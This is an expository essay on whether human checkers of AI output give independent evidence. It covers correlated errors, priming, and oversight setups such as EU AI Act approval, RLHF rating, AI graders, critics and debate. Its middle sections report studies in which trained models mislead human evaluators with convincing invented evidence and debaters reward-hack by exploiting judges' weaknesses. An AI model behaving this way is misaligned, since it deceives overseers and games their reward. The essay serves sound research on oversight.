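If several checkers make unrelated mistakes, we can multiply their ratios. Two independent checkers with a ratio of 4 each have a joint ratio of 16, and only 0.3 per cent of the AI answers they both agree with are wrong. Three primed checkers with a ratio of 1.6 each would together reach about 4, the same as one independent checker. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If all three accept the same plausible wrong answers, the second and third add no evidence.

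Multiplying the ratios requires *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether the answer is right, knowing one checker's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Two good checkers can meet this condition and still agree often, because both are often right. They violate it if they agree on wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict.

The best-known argument for asking more people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form, which assumes that each voter chooses between two options, has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and is right or wrong independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority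 is right 90 per cent of the time with three voters, 94 per cent with five, and 98 per cent with nine.

A secret ballot does not make votes independent in this sense. According to the encyclopedia, people who never communicate still share evidence, training and surroundings, any of which can lead them to the same mistake. Jurors are an extreme case. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that everything jurors know about the crime comes through evidence they have all seen.

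Suppose that in nine recordings out of ten, each listener has an 87.5 per cent chance of hearing the disputed word correctly. In the tenth, a passing lorry makes it sound like another word, and each listener has only a 12.5 per cent chance. Listeners are still right 80 per cent of the time on average. A majority of three is right 87 per cent of the time and a majority of five 89 per cent. Adding more listeners cannot raise this above 90 per cent, because a large group will almost always be wrong about the tenth recording. In the encyclopedia's phrase, the group "cannot beat the facts". Showing every listener the same wrong transcript can mislead them in the same way.

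Statisticians use a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish to estimate how much correlated errors cost:

effective number of checkers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n correlated measurements varies more than the average of n unrelated ones. The formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r) gives the number of unrelated measurements whose average would vary as much, where n is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Five checkers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 checkers with unrelated errors. At that correlation, even a thousand checkers would count as fewer than two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

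In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

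Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, so choosing models from different companies did not help much. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by several percentage points.

People seem less likely than models to make the same mistakes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between four and six independent ones. The comparison favours people, though, because the right answer was whatever most people chose. If the models shared a defensible reading that most people rejected, Kohli's method counts it as a shared error.

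The correlation also does not show what caused it. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) notes that doctors' diagnoses may match because the doctors used the same test results, talked to each other or had the same training. The pattern of agreement can be identical in all three cases, but the remedy is different. Hiding one doctor's diagnosis from the other will not help if both are relying on the same faulty test.

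### Does a second opinion add anything?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. One might think that each additional expert must add some weight. Goldman's argument against this concerns two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim:

1. A piece of evidence should change our confidence in a claim according to its likelihood ratio.
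2. The ratio for X and Y both believing the claim is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by a second ratio: the chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the chance that Y agrees with X if it is false.
3. If Y is just as likely to follow X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1.
4. In that case, Y's agreement adds nothing to X's opinion.

Goldman's clearest example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is as reliable as he is. Even someone who accepts only 40 per cent of the guru's beliefs adds no evidence if he is as likely to accept a false belief as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

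If X is an AI and Y is the person checking it, the second ratio is the likelihood ratio of the checker's agreement. By this argument, the approval of a clerk who never listens is worthless as evidence, but the primed checker's approval is still weak evidence because its ratio, 1.6, is above 1.

Premises 2 and 3 are simple probability, so most of the dispute is about how often people are like the followers and what we may assume when we don't know. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume experts' opinions are related only through their connection with the truth. We could then treat the number of experts who agree as evidence. Goldman answered that this is a poor default because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. It would be an even worse default for a checker known to have seen the answer.

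Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made a more specific objection in 2013, which Barnett sets out and answers in *Belief Dependence*. Suppose you are cheating in a logic exam and see that Chad has copied Beth's answer. If he thought about the answer or about Beth's reliability before copying, his agreement gives you some evidence. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, and Lackey thinks this is enough to explain why his opinion is worthless, so we don't need a rule about independence.

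Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that they never misapply. Without copying one another, they all say that a certain chicken is male. You should be 90 per cent confident, as if you had asked only one of them, because you knew beforehand that the others would say the same. This seems to me a decisive reason not to abandon independence altogether, though Lackey is right that "dependent" covers very different people.

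Her distinction also fits the arithmetic. In one of Barnett's versions of the exam, Chad reviews Beth's answer and has a 50 per cent chance of catching any mistake. He agrees with all her right answers and half of her wrong ones, so his ratio is 2.

Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from opinions we already have. But an unpredictable opinion can also add nothing. In another example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer to a logic problem unless he rolls a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. We can't be certain what he will write, but once we know Beth's answer, we learn nothing more about the problem from his. Similarly, we learn nothing about the answers being checked from a bored checker who rejects every twentieth one to look diligent.

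### Can the clerk rely on what she hears?

A checker who has been primed will usually say that she didn't just follow the transcript, because she heard the word herself. Whether that gives her a reason to believe it is a question about perception, which the philosopher Susanna Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, raises with a story about Jill and Jack. Her argument runs as follows:

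1. Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her.
2. When she meets him, this belief makes him look angry to her. He would not look angry to her otherwise.
3. According to a popular theory known as dogmatism, if something looks a certain way to you, you are justified in believing that it is that way unless you have a reason for doubt.
4. Jill may have no such reason, since she may not know that her belief has affected what she sees.
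5. The theory then implies that she is now justified in believing that Jack is angry.
6. But this is implausible, because the only new support for her belief is an experience that the belief itself produced.
7. So the theory needs to take account of how an experience came about.

Siegel compares Jill's situation to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack a story, Jack forgets where he heard it, and he then tells it back to her. She would be silly to treat his report as confirmation. People normally test their beliefs by looking at the world, but in Jill's case, Siegel writes, "you'll just be checking your beliefs against your beliefs".

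James Pryor, who defends dogmatism, holds that where an experience comes from and what it justifies are separate questions. One argument for this is that if a random jolt to your brain made you see a red cube, you would surely be entitled to believe the cube was there, and Jill can't help what she sees either. Siegel answers that the comparison often fails, because we hold people responsible for confusion, vanity or a refusal to follow the evidence.

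This answer works less well for the clerk, who did nothing worse than read the text that her employer put on the screen. She may well be blameless, but her approval can still be poor evidence, and a lawyer who reads the file cares about what it shows, not whether she deserves criticism.

Another reply is that Jill could not distinguish her experience from one in which Jack really was angry, so the two experiences must justify the same belief. Siegel answers that this assumes the disputed view that only things a person has access to can affect what her experience justifies, so it is unlikely to convince anyone who was undecided about Jill. Jill might also have a reason for doubt, because she can notice that she saw just what she expected. Siegel thinks a rule that counts this as a reason for doubt would be too strict. You expect to find chairs in a classroom, and seeing them still justifies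 believing they are there. Limiting the rule to people who notice that their expectations shaped what they saw would miss anyone who is unaware of it, as primed listeners usually are.

Some philosophers agree that Jill's experience is weak evidence but explain this more simply, by saying that seeing things in this way is unreliable. Siegel acknowledges this explanation as a rival to her own in *(Ir)rational perception*. The simpler explanation makes it easier to say when expectations help. A radiologist's training may change how an X-ray looks to her, and Siegel agrees that the radiologist then learns more from it than a novice would. On the simpler view, her trained perception is better evidence because it varies with whether there is a tumour, whereas Jill's varies with what she already thinks.

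The clerk is most like Jill in a later version of the story, where Jack has left an angry note. The note gives Jill good reason to believe that he is angry before she sees him, and his face would look angry to her whatever his expression. Siegel argues that seeing him adds nothing to the justification for her belief. Her experience would be the same whether or not he was angry, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Likewise, the clerk can be right to trust good software even if she is mistaken in thinking that her own ears have confirmed its answer.

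### Counting the transcript twice

The earlier noisy-street example shows how large this mistake can be. The transcript favoured "bank" by 9 to 1 and the sound slightly favoured "back", so the clerk's combined odds were 6 to 1 for "bank", or 86 per cent.

Suppose she now reasons that the transcript favours "bank" by 9 to 1 and that what she heard favours it by 6 to 1. She multiplies the odds and gets 54 to 1, or 98 per cent. But the transcript was part of the reason she heard "bank", so she has counted it twice. Worse, she has treated the sound as evidence for the transcript, when it was slight evidence against it.

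The lawyer who treats the software and the clerk as two independent witnesses makes the same error. The lawyer could avoid it by using the clerk's final judgment alone, at 86 per cent, or by combining the transcript with a judgment the clerk made without seeing it.

### The best answer and the best check

There is a good case for letting people see earlier answers. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, describe two experts investigating whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The chance of sabotage is 50 per cent before they report, and each expert is wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one version, Bailey, the first expert to report, has read Campbell's findings. Pilditch and colleagues assume this halves Bailey's error rate if Campbell is right and doubles it if Campbell is wrong. The table gives the chance of sabotage after each set of reports.

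| Reports | Bailey read Campbell's findings | They worked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell's report is unknown | 84% | 80% |
| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 60% | 50% |

If we will hear only from Bailey, we should want her to have read Campbell's findings, because she will then make fewer mistakes. But her agreement becomes a weaker check on Campbell. She now agrees 90 per cent of the time when Campbell is right and 40 per cent when Campbell is wrong, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.25. Her disagreement becomes stronger evidence, as the primed checker's did. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that dependence can have these advantages when reports are incomplete or contradict each other.

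Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 online participants how reading Campbell's findings would affect Bailey's accuracy, and then whether the evidence for sabotage was stronger if Bailey had read them or had not. When only Bailey had reported, or when the experts disagreed, the participants' answers matched what their own estimates implied no more often than guessing would have. They tended to prefer that Bailey work independently, even where that was a disadvantage.

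Barnett gives an example of an answer that is likely to be right but adds no evidence to the answers it is based on. Dawn asks three friends for the answer to a logic problem and adopts the majority's. If each friend works alone and is right 80 per cent of the time, Dawn is right about 90 per cent of the time, so hers is the best answer to copy. But anyone who already knows the friends' answers learns nothing from hers.

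In the yes/no example, a manager who wants only the best answer to each question should ignore the independent checker. When the checker disagrees with the AI, the AI is right in 1,900 of 2,300 cases. Letting her overrule it would reduce accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent. Letting the primed checker overrule it would reduce accuracy less, to 92 per cent, because she defers to the AI more often.

A manager who wants to find the AI's errors should instead choose the independent checker, who disputes 400 of the 500 wrong answers, while the primed checker disputes 200. If a specialist then settles every dispute correctly, 1 per cent of all the answers will still be wrong after the independent check and 3 per cent after the primed one. But the specialist has to look at 2,300 answers instead of 675, and whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does.

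Seeing the answer sometimes improves the check too. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check the suggestion "89 and 97" by multiplying. A person who does this will accept nearly every right suggestion and hardly any wrong ones, so her ratio may be far higher than 4. If she worked without seeing the suggestion, she might have no answer of her own to compare with it.

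On Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement can count as evidence if she reached her view separately, or if she examined the first expert's reasons, looked for objections and would have rejected the conclusion had one succeeded. It counts in both cases because she could have disagreed when the first expert was wrong.

Only someone who can judge the reasons can use this second route. Goldman notes that laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Reasons can also mislead trained people. In the skin disease experiment, physicians who thought a quoted passage supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. A checker can test each step of a proof or a sum without relying on the conclusion, but the transcript of an indistinct recording has no steps to test. The clerk has only the sound, which she now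 hears with the suggested word in mind.

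## Which forms of AI oversight assume an independent human judgment?

According to Goldman, a person's agreement can be useful if they reach a separate view or test the reasons. This also applies to people who oversee AI, and each of the four main arrangements for human oversight relies on people doing at least one of the two.

| Arrangement | What the person sees before judging | What the arrangement assumes |
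|---|---|---|
| Approving an important decision | The case and the system's recommendation | She would notice if the recommendation were wrong |
| Rating answers to train a model | The question and one or more of the model's answers | She gives higher ratings to better answers, not just more convincing ones |
| Validating an AI grader | The graded answer, and sometimes the grader's verdict | Her verdict does not depend on the grader's, and she makes different mistakes |
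| Judging difficult work with AI help | The work, plus an AI's criticism, evidence or arguments | She can tell good arguments from bad ones |

### Approving important decisions

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. For example, when a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, an employee reads the application and the recommendation before confirming it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

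These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in Annex I products, such as many medical devices, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

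Article 14 does not say whether the overseer should form a view before seeing the system's output. A bank could presumably show its employee the recommendation first and still meet the awareness requirement by adding a warning about automation bias.

Warnings did not stop people from being misled in the experiments described earlier, whether they came through the experts' correction in the Bain experiment or the AI course for doctors in Pakistan. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warned people in several places that an AI fact-checker's findings could mislead them and that its verdicts could be wrong. Those who saw its verdicts and reasoning still did worse on the cases it got wrong than people who worked without it. None of these experiments compared warned and unwarned people who saw the same suggestion, so the warnings may have reduced the AI's influence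 without eliminating it.

Besides awareness, the Act requires overseers to have the competence and authority to override the system. That helps an employee who would otherwise have to let through a mistake they had spotted, but it does less for one who has looked at the file and sees nothing wrong.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring independence in its rule on remote identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control. But two people can work separately and still both start from the system's match. If it misleads them in the same way, the second approval adds little. For example, several experts verified the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match with Brandon Mayfield.

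### Rating answers to train a model

Developers train many language models partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict these judgments, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

The rater has to see the answer because her job is to judge it. Training can raise her approval rate by making the model give more right answers, as developers intend, or by making its wrong answers harder to reject.

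Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found the second effect in models that were small even at the time. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

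The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Predicted verdicts of people who judged similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Predicted preferences of users of a public chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
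| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become careless. The trained models' wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Some wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

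This makes an evaluator's approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. If she accepts 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, she is at most 1.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, even if she accepts every right answer. Before training, the limit was 2.4 times.

Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a model and found that the later version's mistakes were harder to catch. Their experiment does not show that seeing an answer primed the evaluators, because no group judged the questions without seeing one. Some people would have chosen the same wrong option anyway after three minutes with a long passage. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the mistakes harder to catch.

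Much of the later research on this problem uses a weaker AI as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such results from 2026. In the first, from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training models through debate led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback. In the second, training through debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. We can't assume that human raters would respond as the AI judges did.

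### Validating an AI grader

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers. To test such a grader, they have people judge a sample of the answers and compare the results. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that can serve as a grader. It searched the web and judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Measured against labels from high-quality human raters, it was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for raters recruited online who worked without AI help.

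The New York experiment showed that a score like 87.7 per cent is a fair measure only if the people who made the reference labels had not seen the grader's verdicts.

People can also share a grader's mistakes without seeing its verdicts, as they did in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. The researchers rewarded the model with a crude grader, which accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). People's verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with the full set of tests, which determined whether a program was correct.

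A developer who chose between these two graders by how often they agreed with people would therefore have picked the worse one. The evaluators had not been shown the crude grader's verdicts, but they tended to write a few simple tests themselves, so they missed many of the same errors.

Human judgments are most useful where people and the AI make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and used people's majority verdict for the 280 sentences it was least sure about. People were right 71.3 per cent of the time on these sentences, and the AI 60.5 per cent. Combining the verdicts this way raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

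### Critiques and evidence from an AI

Some work is too difficult for a person to judge without help, so researchers have tried giving the judge an AI assistant. Some of these assistants write critiques that point out possible mistakes. A judge who trusts the critiques too much will reject good work (overcorrection).

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code written by AI. These critics found more bugs than people paid to review the code. The critics also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they evidently did not accept all its criticisms.

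Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's help are useful. They divided raters into ten groups, one of which worked unaided, and focused on the 280 sentences that were hardest for the AI. The most useful help was a list of search results and word-for-word quotations from websites, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the unaided group. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

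These figures imply that unaided raters were about 1.9 times as likely to agree with the AI when it was right as when it was wrong, and that this likelihood ratio was about 2.2 for raters given the evidence. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86 per cent when the AI was right, but they were significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong.

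In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice and did much better without help than raters had in the earlier round. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall.

Giving people time to investigate doesn't necessarily undo the effect of a wrong answer. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers recorded their own judgment before reading GPT-4's answer, then gave a new estimate after reading it. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Afterwards, they were even more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

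Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Another possibility is that online sources made the wrong answers look right to anyone. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73 per cent of the time, about the same as the main groups. Comparing how confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers changed among people who had seen them and people who had not would separate the two explanations.

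### Debate between two AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for different answers while a person judges the debate. Each AI has a reason to point out the other's errors. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, the AI with the true answer should usually win, and training AIs to win should make them more truthful. The judge must be able to recognise the better argument, even if she doesn't know the answer in advance.

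In the first tests with human judges, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, both written by other people. The arguments did not help the judges answer the questions (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The group then added a round of counter-arguments, which made no difference (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

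Longer debates worked better when the judge could not read the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them student debaters, took turns as judges and debaters. The debaters had read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it. They could show the judge short passages, which the software certified as exact quotations. Judges started with almost no idea of the answer, and were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, they were right 74 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and adviser, there was no difference between the two arrangements.

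*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of task and did find a difference. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. This is encouraging after Wen and colleagues' results, because it suggests that an opponent can make persuasive skill useful.

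Newer experiments use judges who already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers claims about COVID-19 and reports that accuracy rose 6.9 per cent with debate and fell 1.3 per cent with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known technologies. Those who judged a debate alone went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those with a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8.

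This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the debate group started below 50 per cent, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had switched to guessing. Judging from the percentages, the group also had only about 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6 per cent from chance. However, two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent, which is hard to explain by guessing. Discussing the debates afterwards did not significantly improve accuracy further.

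Debate does not stop judges from being swayed by presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in one of four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whichever side was right. This may overstate the usual effect, because the experimenters included a debate with such a device only if it had influenced at least one AI judge.

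Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63 per cent) than when it spoke second (41 per cent). But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may be due to the first two stories being easier.

The same experiment provides some evidence that awareness helps. People who correctly identified which side was using a device chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

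### Why competing transcripts failed

A debate resembles the courts' practice of giving jurors competing transcripts, since both present two answers and let someone else choose. Debate helped the judges in the experiments with science fiction stories, but students who heard the Bain call often accepted whichever phrase they had read last.

One difference is that the debate judges had not read the story, so every quotation gave them new information about it, whereas jurors already have the whole recording, and another transcript adds no information about the sound. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently help AI judges who had the same information as the debaters.

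The judges could also rely on the quotations. A debater could choose a misleading passage but could not change its words, and reading a false answer first does not make one printed word look like another. The juror's evidence is less reliable because the suggested phrase can change what she hears when she replays the recording to check it.

An opponent makes the quotations more useful by supplying the context the other side left out. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the single adviser could also use verified quotations, so the further 10 points gained with a debate probably came from having an opponent. Someone defending a rival transcript can point out a missing syllable, but the objection works only if the juror hears that syllable.

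Finally, the judges in the reading experiments knew that one of the two answers was right, so they could identify it by finding a flaw in the other. Jurors can't rely on this method, because both transcripts may be wrong.

Quotations and opposing arguments do not always help, even when combined. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, one group saw two full AI reports, with quotations, arguing for opposite verdicts. These raters were no more accurate than the unaided group, and significantly less accurate than those who saw only one set of evidence. But they could search the web, so they depended less on the AI for information, and neither report included a rebuttal of the other. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored both reports.

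### Which effects are due to priming?

The fact-checking experiment included an unaided group, so it provides direct evidence that an AI's verdict can mislead people who evaluate another AI's output. The medical experiments with unaided comparisons provide similar evidence about people who approve decisions, and the New York experiment provides it about people who make reference labels. All of these experiments show that suggestions change judgments, but they don't show why.

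The evidence for training is less direct. Wen and colleagues showed that human approval can reward convincing mistakes, but everyone in their experiment saw the model's answer before judging the question. Results from other tasks suggest that seeing the answer contributed to the errors, but Wen's experiment can't show by how much. The debate experiments mostly compare one form of assistance with another, so they can't isolate the effect of priming either.

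The evidence that a suggestion changes what people actually perceive comes mainly from studies of degraded speech, so it applies to a person who checks an AI's transcript of a poor recording. It does not justify the same conclusion about someone reading clear text or computer code, where anchoring, trust and lack of effort are more likely to explain the suggestion's influence.

Recchia and colleagues also suggest that an evaluator may be influenced by what she expects a model to say, even if she hasn't seen its answer. They call this "implicit consultancy". Their example is an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as people intend. She already knows what it claims, and its good record on other tasks may incline her to believe it. This is an inference from quiz questions, but if it is right, hiding the model's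 answer would not be enough to make her judgment independent.

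## What keeps a checker's judgment independent, and what does it cost?

Hiding an AI's answer from a checker removes the most direct influence on her judgment, but not her expectations about the answer. The surest method is to use a checker who never sees it. Less demanding methods let the checker see the answer later, or show it and try to get her to resist its influence.

### A second person who never sees the answer

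Census offices used independent coders for this purpose, and researchers have tested a version with AI called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works alone, breaks the tie.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. This procedure was more accurate than the usual one on all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

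Yet when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, and in those cases the tree was about 10 points more accurate than they were.

The difference comes from how each procedure settles a disagreement. People who receive advice tend to keep their own first answer. When that answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept it 80 per cent of the time, but the tie-breaker supported it 47 per cent of the time. The AI evidently tended to make its mistakes on questions that people also found hard.

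The first disagreement is therefore more useful for catching errors than the tie-break. Berger and colleagues' figures imply that the first person disagreed with roughly 57 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 27 per cent of its right ones. She therefore agreed with about 73 per cent of the right answers and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives her agreement a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. That is low for a judgment made without seeing the AI's answer. A more skilled tie-breaker would make better use of the disagreements, and Berger and colleagues suggest giving senior staff this role.

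The procedure needed a tie-breaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task, so each question took 1.2 to 1.5 human judgments on average instead of one. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, so no tie-breaker knew there was a disagreement. Someone who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed might judge differently.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that the tree needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments than a vote among three people and was up to 10 points more accurate. Its advantage over using the AI alone shrinks when people and the AI make the same mistakes.

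### Judging first, then looking

A cold judgment needs only one person, as long as the file keeps both her first answer and her final one.

In an early test with professionals, recording an answer before seeing the AI's took no extra time. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them after recording their own. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

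The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5 per cent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI had disagreed. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, they were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and less often when it was right (94 against 96). With so few radiologists, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

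Doctors in a later trial were more willing to revise. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis before answering scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better. When those who had answered first then saw the analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. The AI on its own scored at least as well as either group, so doctors usually gained by following it.

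Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer can influence the AI's. Doctors who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case. Although the AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering their answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a small sample, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Agreement between a person and the AI is therefore good evidence only if the AI also answers before it receives the person's view.

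An experiment on matching faces lets us compare people's judgments before and after they see an AI's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. In one condition, its answer appeared beside the faces. In another, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI, calculated from the paper's percentages.

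| Judgment | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment, AI's answer hidden | 89% | 26% | 3.5 |
| Final judgment, after any reveal | 96% | 38% | 2.5 |
| AI's answer visible from the start | 94% | 28% | 3.3 |

People who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no sign that anything was wrong, and some who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. The final judgments were accurate overall (93.2 per cent) but were the weakest of the three checks. The wrong answers involved only nine pairs of faces, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, a system that overwrites the first judgment with the final one loses the better evidence about the AI.

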